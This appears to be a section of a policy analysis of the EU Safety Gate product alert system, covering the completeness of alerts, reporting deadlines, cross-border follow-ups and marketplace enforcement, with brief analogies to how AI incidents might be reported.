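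The flat number of alerts is weak evidence, because it is disputed whether the alerts reflect the real danger. The count has also more than doubled since 2022. Shops can produce most of the complaints even if their goods are safer, because people buy far more from them than from distant sellers. Alleweldt and colleagues put online purchases from outside the EU at less than 1% of retail turnover. In a joint test of 89 activity toys, such as swings and climbing frames, 8% of the samples bought online passed, compared with 37% of those from shops, according to EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules*. The sample was small and the authorities did not pick it at random, but the result points the opposite way from the complaints.

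Temu's *Statement to Danish Consumer Council* (2025) disputes complaints about a bent plug pin and a cracked casing by citing the sellers' own certificates and test reports. Temu looked at the products again after the testers sent more technical information. Even a genuine certificate may not describe the item in the parcel. In a joint test of safety shoes, authorities in eight countries found that 82% of 83 models broke the rules on safety or paperwork, The Brussels Times reported in October (*Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines*, 2026). The Commission said several results suggested that prototypes may pass certification while the shoes on sale do not.

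Targeting can also hide dangers, because a dangerous product in a category that nobody suspects will probably be missing from both the alerts and the test results. The authorities retested slime partly because it had already led to many alerts, so that sample was not independent of Safety Gate. According to Toy Industries of Europe's *New EU Safety Gate report* (2026), toys produce more alerts because inspectors check them more often than most other products. Consumer groups also test toys and chargers repeatedly.

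## How complete the alerts are, according to studies that graded them

An inspector who receives an alert has to find the product in a shop, warehouse or online listing using only the details in the alert. In a 2021 study for the think tank ECIPE, Purves and Echikson scored 918 alerts by how many such details each contained.

### The grading scheme

The alerts came from 33 weekly lists published between January and August 2020. Purves and Echikson left out cars, because car makers already run an effective recall system. They also set aside 102 alerts sent "for information", the category that then included the vaguest warnings. After talking to product safety experts, they chose eight criteria worth 100 points in total. An alert earned either all the points for a criterion or none.

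| Criterion | Points | Alerts that met it | Average points lost | Baby teether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name, even a generic one | 20 | just over 80% | 4 | 0 |
| Brand | 20 | 74% | 5 | 0 |
| Model name or number | 10 | about 80% | 2 | 0 |
| Two further details (weight, size, colour, serial number) | 10 | 40% | 6 | 0 |
| Clear picture | 10 | 98% | 0 | 10 |
| Description of the risk | 10 | 100% | 0 | 10 |
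| Measure taken | 10 | 94% | 1 | 10 |
| Recall information | 10 | 6% | 9 | 0 |

The points lost on each criterion are the points it is worth multiplied by the share of alerts that missed it. These losses add up to 27, which fits the average score of 72.8.

The last column shows the score of a silicone baby teether, alert A12/00963/20 from July 2020. An authority had ordered a recall, so parents needed to recognise the teether at home. The alert had a photograph, a description of the danger and the recall order, but no name, brand, model number, barcode or recall page. It scored 30, the lowest in the sample. Nearly every alert has a picture, a risk and a measure, so 30 is in effect the bottom of the scale.

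The study cites the United Kingdom's 2016 alert on the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, a phone that could overheat and explode, as a good example. The alert scored 90 and lacked only a link to Samsung's recall page or a contact. The American notice on the same phone listed its four colours, told owners to stop using it immediately and explained how to claim a refund. The British alert was much less clear about what owners should do, but it lost only ten points for this.

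### How many alerts identified the product

Of the 918 alerts, 14 (1.5%) met every criterion and scored 100, another 207 scored 90, and 307 (a third) scored 60 or less.

That last figure makes the alerts look worse than they are. Only 58 alerts, or 6.3%, had a working link to a company's recall page, so about 94% would have fallen short on this point alone. Many alerts report a sales ban or a border refusal and have no recall to link to. Purves and Echikson reasonably argue that such an alert should still tell owners what to do with the product. But they also write that only the 14 perfect alerts had all the information for "efficient and accurate product identification". This doesn't follow, because a recall link does not help an inspector recognise a product.

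The study's figures allow a better estimate. If only alerts with a working link earned the recall points, at most 44 alerts had a link but fell short of a perfect score. So at least 163 of the 207 alerts that scored 90 points lost points only for lacking the link. With the 14 perfect alerts, that makes at least 177, about one in five, that fully identified the product by the study's criteria.

Some alerts give few details for identifying the product. In one, the main clue to the identity of a light purple yoga mat was a small black stopper on its carrying cord. In another, a photograph of a necklace containing cadmium showed a set of numbers, with no explanation of whether they were a barcode, a batch number or a model number. A USB charger had no name, brand or barcode, and a quick online search found dozens like it.

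Some alerts had no recall link even though the company had a recall page. The fashion chain Primark recalled a pair of shoes and a bracelet, but only the alert on the shoes had a link. The link for a toy slime kit led to an error page.

### Missing fields from 2013 to 2019

Traceability is the ability to follow a product back to its maker and forward to the people who bought it. In their evaluation for the Commission, Alleweldt and colleagues counted how often alerts about serious risks lacked the information needed to do this. In 2019, 36% had no manufacturer listed, 20% lacked details of the brand or of the batch number or barcode, and 12% had no type or model. Only the reporting of the manufacturer and of the batch number or barcode had clearly improved since 2013.

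The two studies agree more closely than they appear to. The evaluation found that 20% of alerts lacked a brand in 2019, while ECIPE found 26% in 2020. But the evaluation's data seem to include cars, which made up about a fifth of all alerts in 2020 and presumably all had brands. Excluding cars would raise the evaluation's figure to about 25%.

The ECIPE scheme gives no points for naming the manufacturer, although the evaluation found that field blank more often than any other. This matters because one factory can sell the same charger under several brands. An inspector who knows the manufacturer can ask about all of these brands, but would probably miss the others if given only one brand name.

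Alleweldt and colleagues also found that products sold online were twice as likely to lack tracing details. When a seller outside the EU ships a parcel directly to a shopper, there may be no importer, and the marketplace may be the only company with any information about the seller. The 2001 directive did not explicitly require marketplaces to collect or share that information.

### Why fireworks alerts beat jewellery alerts

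The quality of an alert depended heavily on the type of product. All 11 alerts on fireworks scored above 80, and cosmetics averaged 81.2. More than half of the 41 alerts on jewellery scored 50 or less, and two thirds of those on machine tools such as metal grinders and lawn mowers scored 60 or less. Purves and Echikson attribute the good scores to the extensive rules on fireworks and cosmetics. Jewellery often comes in small quantities from small companies outside the EU, with little packaging and few marks.

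The data on missing fields support this explanation. According to Alleweldt and colleagues, blank fields were typical of alerts for laser pointers, lighters, jewellery and decorative articles, which had no safety law of their own and so fell under the general directive. That directive required producers to provide information for tracing a product, but gave a name or a batch number only as examples. Austria let companies choose how to comply, and Malta accepted a model number alone if the paperwork linked it to the producer. No country required a barcode. A necklace could therefore lawfully carry no brand, so an authority that banned it for its cadmium would have no brand to put in the alert.

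Differences between countries were much less clear. Germany published a necklace alert without a name, brand or model, and an earring alert with many details and a recall link. Lithuania published a good alert on a fuel additive and a poor one on windscreen washer fluid. A single authority filed both a good and a bad alert on USB chargers.

But this was a weak test of whether countries differ. With 918 alerts from about thirty countries, the average country had only thirty in the sample, and some must have had only a handful. Countries also report such different mixes of products that a plain average would mislead. Denmark's alerts in 2022 were mostly about fireworks, so it would have looked excellent whatever its officials did. A fair comparison would have to compare Danish toy alerts with German toy alerts, and for most countries the sample was too small for that.

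The differences between products suggest that an alert can be no better than the marks on the product. This applies to the brand and model number, the details an inspector is most likely to search for. Machine tools complicate this explanation because their alerts were poor even though machinery has its own EU directive. A maker that ignores the rules on blade guards may well ignore the rules on labels too, so the worst products could also be the hardest to trace.

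The marks on a product, its brand and model, account for only 7 of the 27 points that the average alert lost. The product name, further details and recall information account for 19. An official could have supplied a name, since the scheme accepted generic ones such as "toy light". An official with the product at hand could also have noted its colour and measured it, but 60% of alerts gave fewer than two such details.

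An authority reporting an AI incident would face both problems, poor descriptions and missing model names. It could always describe what happened, but it might have no way to find out which model a company's service runs on if the company had not disclosed it. Regulators can improve descriptions with training and better forms, but getting the model names requires a duty on companies to disclose them.

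### Complaints from the people who use the alerts

Alleweldt and colleagues draw on an earlier study that surveyed authorities, businesses, consumer groups and others about the alerts. Four in ten of the 81 authorities that responded chose the lack of information for tracing products as one of the main problems, as did about a third of the 138 other respondents. Difficulties over risk assessment and delays were also among the most common complaints. Most respondents still thought the system worked at least moderately well.

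Retailers sometimes could not tell from an alert what they were supposed to do, and other respondents wanted the technical reasons behind the warning. Industry associations said that some alerts were wrong because authorities had misread a safety standard, cited the wrong one or put a product in the wrong category.

Companies have an interest in disputing alerts about their own products, so it helps to know how often other authorities disagreed. From 2013 to 2019, risk assessments in 190 alerts led to disputes within the network, equal to about 1.4% of the 13,445 serious-risk alerts that countries filed in that period.

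This low rate is only partly reassuring. An authority can dispute a risk assessment only if it has examined the product, and in many cases no second authority did. A wrong barcode or product category could easily stop an inspector from finding the product, but it would not lead to a dispute about risk.

### How far to trust the ECIPE scores

Amazon and Rakuten paid for the ECIPE study. Echikson also consults for Rakuten and helps represent it in the Product Safety Pledge, in which marketplaces promise to remove dangerous listings. Marketplaces benefit if poor alerts are blamed for their delays. The blank fields the study reports are probably real, since anyone can look up the alerts and the Commission-funded evaluation found similar gaps. The funding gives more reason to question the study's emphasis than its data. The study recommends that authorities improve their alerts, but it does not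 measure how often a marketplace had the seller's details and could have filled the gap.

Purves and Echikson gave the name and the brand twice as many points as any other criterion, and they concede that any scoring method is partly subjective. With equal weights for all eight criteria, the average falls only from 72.8 to about 72, while the teether's score rises to 37.5 and the Galaxy Note 7's falls to 87.5.

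A bigger weakness is that a filled field earns full points even if its content is useless or wrong. The compliance company LegitScript counted 16 alerts on confirmed counterfeits between January and July 2026, and 15 of them were for fakes of toys by Pop Mart, the company behind the Labubu dolls (*EU & UK Product Safety Alert Intelligence*, 2026). An alert on such a toy could earn 20 points for naming a company that did not make it.

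The researchers also saw only the public pages, so inspectors with access to the restricted files may have known much more than the scores reflect. The scores are fair for shoppers, shops and marketplaces, because they too have only the public pages. The authorities in the survey could open the restricted files, yet four in ten still named untraceable products as a main problem.

Timing may have affected the scores. Purves and Echikson read the alerts between September and December 2020, and authorities can add details later. A 2005 alert about a child's jacket named no brand when they first checked it, but later included the brand, H&M, and reference numbers. They write that many incomplete alerts never seem to be updated. The pandemic probably made little difference to the average, since the share of poor scores among COVID-19 products with a serious risk was only slightly higher than in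 the whole sample. It did affect the pictures, as ten of the 17 alerts with unusable images concerned products such as masks and sterilising lamps, apparently because the sellers' own photographs were bad.

### Alerts under the new rules

Since 13 December 2024, the European Commission's delegated regulation has listed what an alert must contain. This includes nearly everything in the ECIPE scheme, plus the manufacturer's full contact details, the importers and retailers, and the web address and identifier of any online offer. Pictures must be in colour and high resolution. If possible, the authority must also specify whether the identifying data come from the manufacturer's own marks or from a label an importer added.

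Most of the identifying and tracing details are compulsory only "when available". An authority that does not know a product's brand name can leave the field blank, as long as it explains the gap and fills it once the information is available. If the country does not answer the Commission's questions by a set deadline, the Commission decides whether to publish the alert anyway. Allowing incomplete alerts seems sensible, because a vague warning about a choking hazard is better than none. But it means that a stricter list of fields will not by itself produce complete alerts.

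Nobody seems to have repeated the ECIPE grading on alerts filed under these rules. Of the first 21 alerts in the European Commission's weekly list from mid-November 2025, 12 have an empty brand field, so blank fields remain common eleven months into the new rules. This small sample can't show that alerts have become worse since 2020, because 11 of the alerts concern toys and a few countries filed most of the 21. The three cosmetics, all nail products from Malta, each have a brand, a name and a barcode.

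One of the 21, French alert SR/03956/25, concerns another teether, which is purple and Y-shaped. Like the 2020 teether, it has no brand and no name beyond the type of product, but it does have model numbers, a colour and a batch number. If the photograph is clear, the alert would score 50 on the ECIPE scale, 20 points more than the 2020 alert. It also includes the number of the eBay offer, which adds no points but lets eBay find the listing at once. The number is less useful for finding the same teether from another seller.

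Some of the completed fields are doubtful. A Latvian alert on a set of 27 rings includes the code "12345678HB", which looks like a placeholder. In a German alert on balloons, the brand field is empty and the model field contains what appear to be two brand names, so a search by brand could miss the alert. Recall information is also still incomplete. Six of the 21 alerts report a recall, and only two of those link to a recall page.

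Other countries can sometimes find a product even when the alert gives no brand. Of the 12 alerts without a brand, six list at least one other country that found the product and took a measure. Five of those six mention Temu or Amazon as a place of sale. Ireland, for example, found a plush duck from Temu although the Latvian alert had neither a brand nor a model number. For goods sold online, the name of the marketplace and a good picture may deserve more weight than ECIPE gives them.

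Later data cover only one field, the country of origin. LegitScript found it missing from 216 of 1,952 Safety Gate alerts (11%) from January to July 2026. In the UK's separate national database the share was 12%. Purves and Echikson blame uneven alerts partly on Europe's many authorities and languages, and contrast them with the American and Australian systems, which each have one agency in charge. The British figure is weak evidence against this, since the UK has a single government and a common language but about the same gap. However, local councils file most British alerts, so the UK system is not fully centralised either.

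Information is also missing earlier, in the listings where authorities often start. The European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* (2025) covers 1,741 offers of childcare articles on 47 marketplaces. A quarter of the offers gave no information about the manufacturer, and another 23% gave only part of it. Some named a responsible person in the EU that did not exist, or a business that did not know it had been named. On the largest platforms, 65% of offers gave full manufacturer details, compared with 24% on smaller ones.

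Inspectors judged that 95% of the offers identified the product properly. That test was easy to pass, because an image or a barcode could be enough, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes results of its first product surveillance test* (2025). Full manufacturer details appeared in 52% of offers, so at most 52% met all the information requirements. The 58% in the second sweep therefore suggests a modest improvement, although the two sweeps did not cover the same products and marketplaces.

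Anyone who repeats the ECIPE grading will need to score each product type separately. If cosmetics alerts still average about 81 points and all other alerts stay near 72, the surge in cosmetics alerts since 2022 would by itself raise the overall average by roughly two points.

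## How long alerts take, according to authorities and the legal deadlines

A complete alert still doesn't help other countries if the product has sold out before the alert arrives. The 2001 directive required countries to report measures against serious risks immediately, and the European Commission's 2019 guidelines specified how many days that meant. The GPSR set new limits in December 2024.

### The deadlines before and after December 2024

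The 2019 guidelines had an ordinary track and an emergency track. The emergency track covered products that threatened lives or had killed someone, and other cases that called for emergency action by every country.

| Step | 2019, ordinary serious risk | 2019, emergency | GPSR, any serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country sends an alert after a measure | 10 days | 3 days | 4 working days |
| Commission checks the alert and passes it on | 5 days | 3 days | 4 working days |
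| Other countries search for the product and act | 45 days | 20 days | No deadline |
| Other countries report back | 5 days after finding the product | 3 days after finding the product | 4 working days after acting |
| Country updates its alert | 5 days | 5 days | "Without undue delay" |

An emergency alert began with a call to a mobile phone at the Commission. The Commission and the national contact points had to be reachable at all hours, including weekends, and a country could not hold back an alert about a life-threatening product because some details were missing. The guidelines did let a country exceed a deadline if it had a good reason. The evaluation by Alleweldt and colleagues gives the deadline for sending an ordinary serious-risk alert as five days, but the guidelines set it at ten.

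The consolidated GPSR (European Union, 2026) sets the same deadlines for all serious risks. Four working days are four to six calendar days, ignoring public holidays. An ordinary alert should therefore reach other countries within 10 to 12 calendar days of the measure, compared with 15 under the guidelines. The limit is now longer for the most dangerous products, because the emergency track allowed only six days in total. Authorities must still file "without delay", so they should send an alert about a deadly product well before the limit.

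In emergencies, the regulation lets the Commission ban a product throughout the EU with immediate effect, provided that no other procedure can deal with the risk and only EU-wide measures would remove it.

The 10 to 12 days also start only once the file is complete and the country has answered the European Commission's questions. An alert with gaps can be delayed twice, first while the Commission waits for details and again while inspectors abroad work out which product to look for. The Commission set no separate time limit for national contact points' own checks, so these presumably have to fit into the four working days for sending the alert.

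Authorities no longer have a deadline for searching the market. Under the guidelines, other countries had 45 days after receiving an ordinary alert to look for the product and act. The GPSR sets a time limit only for reporting action already taken, so an authority could leave an alert unread for a year without missing any deadline in the regulation's article on alerts.

### Late alerts that break no rule

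Under both sets of rules, the deadline for sending an alert is counted from when the authority adopts a measure against the product, not from when the danger is discovered. If an inspector finds a dangerous toy in January and the authority bans it in June, an alert sent three days after the ban is on time. Alleweldt and colleagues concluded that serious delays could occur without any breach of the guidelines, because the delay often happens while authorities are formally adopting a measure.

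A deadline that started at detection would be harder to enforce, because "detection" could mean the purchase of a sample, a failed test or the completed risk assessment. Bans are dated, so the Commission can check whether an alert came within four working days of one, but it would have to rely on the authority to say when an inspector first became suspicious.

For voluntary measures, the new deadline may start running too early. Under the guidelines, an authority had ten days from when it learned what the company had done. Under the GPSR, the period starts when the measure is taken, even if a company took it. As the rule is worded, an authority could already be late when a company reports a recall a week after making it.

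### What the authorities reported about delay

Alleweldt and colleagues present a survey that asked market surveillance authorities how long they take on average to send an alert after detecting a dangerous product. Of the 37 that answered, 20 reported more than two weeks, six two weeks and 11 a week or less. Cyprus put its average at 20 days, and an authority in another country estimated 60 days.

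These figures are probably too low. Many of the authorities that reported short times prepare an alert and then send it to their national contact point, which needs time for its own checks. An authority may know when it sent the alert but not when the Commission received it.

The sample is also small. Another question in the same survey got 81 answers from authorities, so more than half may have been unable or unwilling to estimate their delay. Authorities that don't track their delays may well be slower than the rest.

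An average can also hide very slow cases. Greece reported an average of one week, but sent one alert a year and a half after detection. For a true average of one week, it would have needed to send at least 77 other alerts on the day of detection. The Greek figure must therefore describe a typical case, and other countries may have answered in the same way.

None of these numbers comes from dated records. In one case that can be measured, the Danish saw head appeared on the public list about six months after its listing was removed. The guidelines gave Denmark and the Commission 15 days in total, counted from when the Danish authority learned of the removal. The public alert does not show when that was, or whether the Commission sent questions back, so the delay may not have been Denmark's fault. In another dated case, the joint tests of electric heaters had led to no alert after six months.

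Two cases are too few to show how long alerts usually take, but the restricted files could probably be used to work this out. Since December 2024, an alert must include test reports with the dates of the tests and, when available, the date the measure took effect. Comparing these dates with the date the Commission validated the alert would show how long each stage took. No published study seems to have done this.

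Anyone comparing delays over time will have to separate the types of hazard. Alerts on BMHCA rarely have to wait for laboratory tests, so the thousands filed since 2022 would shorten the average delay even if authorities had become no faster with chargers and toys.

### Where the time goes

Laboratory testing delays many alerts. German authorities complained that there were too few public testing laboratories, and some federal states have none. Without test results, authorities often cannot establish the serious risk that makes an alert compulsory. In the Czech Republic, where officials waited for complete certainty, laboratory results took about a month to confirm.

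An alert can also pass through several offices in its own country. Czech regional hygiene stations reported to the Main Hygiene Station at the Ministry of Health, which informed the ministry's contact point. That contact point then informed the national contact point at the Ministry of Industry and Trade. Czech authorities were supposed to notify the national contact point within about two weeks, or a month at most, and it then had 48 hours to enter the alert. The one-month limit was much longer than the EU's ten days, although part of the month may have covered work done before a measure was taken.

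In Malta, a single directorate detects dangerous products, assesses them and sends the alerts. Malta reported that this took one week on average, depending mainly on whether officers were free to do the assessment, and only a few hours in the more serious cases. It sends an alert once it concludes that a product is *likely* to pose a serious risk, whereas Czechia requires certainty. This lower standard of proof may explain Malta's speed as much as its simple structure does. Alleweldt and colleagues found too little data to tell whether centralised countries are generally faster.

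Sweden's product safety law requires the authority to seek a voluntary solution with the company first, except in urgent cases, and this negotiation takes time. If the talks fail and the authority considers the risk serious, it must adopt a compulsory measure. The average time from detection to alert was more than two weeks.

Negotiation can also be faster. Austrian law likewise prefers voluntary measures, and companies there often start a recall before the authority acts, according to *Study for the preparation of an Implementation Report* (Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues, 2020). Negotiation probably saves time when the company agrees that its product is dangerous, because the authority can then skip the formal procedure. Otherwise, the talks only postpone that procedure.

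Objections and appeals can cause the longest delays. Poland, which waits for a final decision, takes about four weeks to hear the trader and declare a product dangerous, and any appeal adds to that. The Greek case that took a year and a half was cited as an example of the delays that companies' objections, or legal obstacles to completing a measure, can cause.

Poland's practice was hard to reconcile with the 2019 guidelines, which required an alert immediately after an authority adopted a compulsory measure. The deadlines applied even if an appeal was likely or under way. The GPSR's article on alerts does not mention appeals. Its deadline of four working days runs from when the measure "is taken", so a country could argue that a measure under appeal does not yet count. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of a rapid alert, but the GPSR rules it out less clearly than the guidelines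 did.

### One charger, from purchase to follow-up

Suppose an inspector buys a suspect phone charger on day 0. No published case gives a date for every step, so this example uses durations reported by national authorities. Laboratory tests take a month, as in the Czech Republic, and the trader's hearing takes four weeks, as in Poland. The other steps take as long as the law allows, with four working days counted as six calendar days. The example also assumes that the file is complete and nobody appeals.

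| Event | Under the 2019 guidelines | Under the GPSR |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector buys the charger | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Laboratory confirms a serious fault | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Authority hears the trader and bans the charger | Day 58 | Day 58 |
| Country sends the alert | Day 68 | Day 64 |
| Other countries receive the alert | Day 73 | Day 70 |
| A second country finds the charger and acts | Day 118 | No deadline; day 160 if it takes three months |
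| The second country reports back | Day 123 | Day 166 |

In Austria, reacting to an alert could take one day if the authority could contact the company directly, or two to three months if inspectors had to visit remote shops. Even two months would have exceeded the 45 days in the guidelines.

Under the GPSR, other countries receive the alert after 70 days, and the legal deadlines start running only after the first 58. The new deadlines save only three days in this example. If the charger had killed someone, the old emergency track would have required the alert to arrive by day 64, six days earlier than the new limit. Under either set of rules, an appeal could add months in a country that waits for a final decision.

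An early alert would make a much bigger difference. If the risk were urgent and the authority sent an alert "for information" when the laboratory confirmed the fault on day 30, other countries could have the warning by about day 36, or 34 days sooner. They would not have to act on it, so the gain would depend on how seriously they took a provisional warning.

Delays would matter even more for AI because a provider could update a model several times in 70 days. A regulator abroad might then receive a warning about a version that is no longer available.

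### Early warning and fairness to the accused company

A company can lose its sales in thirty countries because of a mistaken alert. The error can also spread, since authorities elsewhere must presume a product dangerous after one country's decision. A hearing gives the company a chance to show that the laboratory tested the wrong model or that the product was counterfeit. But while authorities wait, people in other countries may go on buying and using a dangerous product.

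The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the product really poses a serious risk, *H* the harm that an earlier warning would prevent if it does, and *C* the damage to the company if it doesn't. An early alert does more good than harm on average if:

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

In the 2019 joint tests, about 11% of the products that authorities picked posed a serious risk. At that probability, an alert before testing would be justified only if *H* were at least about eight times *C*. If a laboratory result raises the probability to 95%, *H* needs to be only about a nineteenth of *C*. On these figures, waiting for a test is usually easy to defend, but waiting for the end of an appeal is not, unless there is real doubt about the test or the product's identity.

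An unfounded German alert can make the state liable, but if the authority waits and a dangerous charger burns down a flat in Portugal, a claim is much less likely. Officials who think mainly of the consequences for their own authority will therefore tend to wait longer than would be best for Europe as a whole. A regulator in an AI network could have the same incentive, because an unfounded warning about a provider could bring a lawsuit at home, while a correct one would mostly benefit people abroad.

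The Polish office wants protection against claims. This would let officials file alerts sooner, but an innocent trader would still lose money unless someone else paid compensation.

Mistaken alerts can be corrected or withdrawn, but this doesn't restore the sales a company lost in the meantime. Under the guidelines, a country could ask the Commission to withdraw an alert if the risk assessment proved wrong or a court overturned the measure, and could have the public summary taken down temporarily while it checked its assessment. The current rules let a country request removal "in duly justified cases", and removing an alert from the restricted system also removes it from the public website. Companies can also ask a contact point to have missing information added to an alert, which may help a maker whose safe product resembles the one in a vague warning.

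Keeping an early alert confidential would reduce *C* without delaying the warning. Under the guidelines, the Commission published an alert "for information" only if the country that sent it asked for publication. Thirty authorities could then look for a product while its maker was still contesting the test, without shoppers or competitors hearing of the accusation. The 2024 rules provide for publishing selected information after the Commission validates an alert, and they have no separate rule for early alerts. A country that wants to warn only other authorities must now request confidentiality and justify it, which gives a cautious official another reason to wait for the final decision.

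## What other countries do after an alert

The main record of how the other 29 countries respond to an alert is their follow-up reports. According to official indicators, the share of alerts with at least one follow-up rose from an average of 39% in 2011 to 2013 to 49% in 2019. Over the same period, the number of follow-ups per serious-risk alert rose from 1.03 to 2.16.

If both indicators cover roughly the same alerts, alerts with any follow-up averaged 2.6 follow-ups in the early years and 4.4 in 2019. Most of the growth therefore came from more countries responding to the same alerts, but half of all alerts still had no follow-up.

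Vehicle recalls probably account for part of this. A car maker that recalls a model usually does so in every country where it sold the car, so a dozen authorities can each report a recall without having searched for anything. Alleweldt and colleagues found that, excluding vehicle recalls, the number of alerts had been falling for several years by 2020. The yearly total had barely moved, so vehicles must have made up a growing share of it. If that share grew by ten percentage points and each vehicle alert drew five more follow-ups than other alerts, the ratio would rise by 0.5, a little under half of the actual increase, even if no authority worked harder.

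### Follow-ups per alert since 2020

The European Commission's yearly totals allow a similar calculation for later years.

| Year | Alerts | Follow-ups | Follow-ups per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,253 | 5,377 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 2,117 | 3,932 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 4,137 | 4,279 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 4,671 | 5,794 | 1.2 |

The older indicator's 2.16 for 2019 and this series' 2.4 for 2020 are not directly comparable, because the two count different things. The yearly totals include lower-risk alerts, which other countries need not follow up. They also presumably include follow-ups to alerts from earlier years. When the number of alerts is growing fast, this makes the ratio look lower than it is, because some responses to the new alerts arrive a year later.

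The lower-risk alerts probably matter less than they seem to. From 2013 to 2019, countries filed about 1,920 serious-risk alerts a year, out of 2,000 to 2,450 in total. Leaving out all the others would have raised the ratio by little more than a quarter at most. That isn't enough to hide a fall of more than half, unless serious-risk alerts have since become a much smaller share of the total.

### Why the ratio fell

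The fall began before the wave of perfume alerts. Between 2020 and 2022, alerts dropped by 6% and follow-ups by 27%. Alerts that nobody follows up can lower the ratio but not the number of follow-ups, so something else must have changed. The United Kingdom left the system after 2020 and stopped contributing follow-ups, but one country out of 31 is unlikely to have sent a quarter of them. The number of follow-ups in 2020 may also have been unusually high, because many countries were looking for the same faulty masks during the pandemic.

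From 2022 to 2024, by contrast, the number of alerts almost doubled, while follow-ups grew by only 9%. Cosmetics accounted for about 1,280 of the 2,020 extra alerts, so the change in the mix of products may explain the difference. Inspectors who already check perfume labels for the banned fragrance BMHCA have little need of foreign alerts to find more perfumes that contain it.

Even if cosmetics alerts drew no follow-ups at all, this explanation would not fully explain the drop from 2022 to 2024. Under that assumption, the other alerts had about 2.1 follow-ups each in 2022, 1.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. At the 2022 rate, the other alerts of 2024 would have drawn about 1,200 more follow-ups than countries sent. The assumption explains most of the gap between 2022 and 2025, but it is surely too strong, because some countries must have found the same perfumes.

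The workload explanation fits the years up to 2024 better. Countries filed about eight alerts per working day in 2022 and about nineteen in 2025. If each authority has time to pursue only a certain number of foreign warnings, total follow-ups will stay roughly level however many alerts arrive, which is close to what happened between 2022 and 2024. Comparing alerts within one product type would be a better test. If follow-ups per toy alert fell while total alerts rose, the cause would be workload rather than perfume.

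In 2025 follow-ups grew by 35% and alerts by only 13%. This was the first full year in which countries had to report searches that found nothing, so part of the increase may come from the new reporting requirement. At the 2024 ratio of follow-ups to alerts, countries would have sent about 4,830 follow-ups in 2025, or 960 fewer than they did. If one follow-up in six reported an unsuccessful search that nobody would have reported a year earlier, enforcement did not improve.

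### What silence can mean

As the Danish list showed, a missing follow-up can have several meanings. Safety Gate records only some of the possible outcomes.

| What happened in the receiving country | Recorded before December 2024 | Recorded now | Country named on the public page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody searched | No | No | No |
| Inspectors searched specifically and did not find it | Only if the country chose to report it | Yes, by law | No |
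| Inspectors found it and took a measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors found it, took no measure and explained why | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectors found it and did not report it | No | No | No |

The new rule on unsuccessful searches should help the Commission and the national authorities. If Portugal reports that it looked for a charger and found none, they can tell that it didn't just leave the alert unopened. Shoppers and researchers gain much less because they see only the public page.

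The average number of follow-ups can't show how hard authorities try, either. Ignoring reports of unsuccessful searches, it depends on three things:

*follow-ups per alert = other countries where the product is on sale × share of them that find it × share of those that report it*

If the typical product was on sale in four other countries, the 2025 figure of 1.24 means that about 31% of them found and reported it, which would be respectable. If it was on sale in twenty, only 6% did. Four countries is plausible for a lamp that one importer supplies to a few shops, but twenty is probably closer for an item on a marketplace that delivers all over Europe. As marketplaces grow, the same ratio represents a weaker response.

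Ireland found both the Baby Shark toy reported by Finland and the plush duck reported by Latvia, but two cases don't show that it is the most active country. Ranking countries by follow-ups would be as misleading as ranking them by alerts, because a country that often files first, or whose shops stock few imported goods, has fewer products to follow up. A fairer measure would be the share of relevant alerts after which each country searches for the product. The reports of unsuccessful searches might eventually make it possible to calculate that share, if countries send them.

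A country's silence after an AI incident report would be just as ambiguous, though perhaps easier to resolve. A regulator that hears of a chatbot fault can try the same questions on the version available in its own country, without visiting a shop.

### Dangerous products that stay on sale

The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the application of the market surveillance provisions* (2017) examined the rules in force since 2010 for products with EU-wide requirements. It found that market surveillance authorities "rarely restrict the marketing of a product" after learning of another authority's measures. It did not attribute this to a lack of information or channels, since it found a "plethora" of mechanisms for cooperation.

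This can be true even though 39% of alerts had at least one follow-up in roughly the same years. Alerts averaged about one follow-up each, spread over some 29 receiving countries, so the average country responded to about 3.5% of alerts. A single authority therefore rarely acted on a foreign warning, partly because many of the products were not on sale in its country.

Other reasons reflect weaknesses in enforcement. The evaluators found that authorities had trouble contacting the responsible company even when it was in another EU country, and that their budgets bore no relation to the size of the markets they supervised. According to Alleweldt and colleagues, some authorities had no clear power to buy products online anonymously, some had no money for it, and some did not have a credit card. In a few countries inspectors could not legally conceal who they were. An inspector could therefore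 find a product online that looked like the one in an alert and have no way to get it.

The GPSR has since removed some of the legal obstacles, so the 2017 evaluation is out of date on authorities' powers, though probably less so on staff and money.

Authorities and other stakeholders also told Alleweldt and colleagues that unsafe and recalled products kept reappearing on online marketplaces. In 2025, the Commission's webcrawler found more than 20,800 products online that already had an alert. Countries filed only 4,671 alerts that year, so most of the finds must be repeated offers of the same model or products from older alerts.

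These finds are the strongest sign that an alert often fails to stop sales, because in each case some authority had already identified the danger. They don't show which country failed to act, how long the offers had been online, or how many shoppers bought something. Some may be false matches, since one unbranded necklace looks much like another. A high number also partly reflects a good crawler, without which the same offers would have stayed online and uncounted.

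A listing can also return after an authority has done everything right. In November 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Temu had not done enough to keep illegal products off its marketplace. *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission found Temu often penalised a single store and not the seller behind it, who could keep selling through another. Temu disagrees with the findings. If they are right, a seller could replace its listings within days, even after thirty authorities had each had one removed.

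Even a follow-up that reports a recall is weak evidence that people are safer. Alleweldt and colleagues judged that recalls recover relatively few products from their owners.

### One enforcer or thirty

The Temu case also supports central enforcement. Because the Commission supervises the largest platforms directly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it did not have to wait for thirty national authorities to find the same toy on Temu. In May 2026 it fined Temu 200 million euros for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

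In other areas the Commission mostly coordinates, and it can't currently enforce consumer law directly. On 11 November 2026 it proposed that it should investigate large breaches itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

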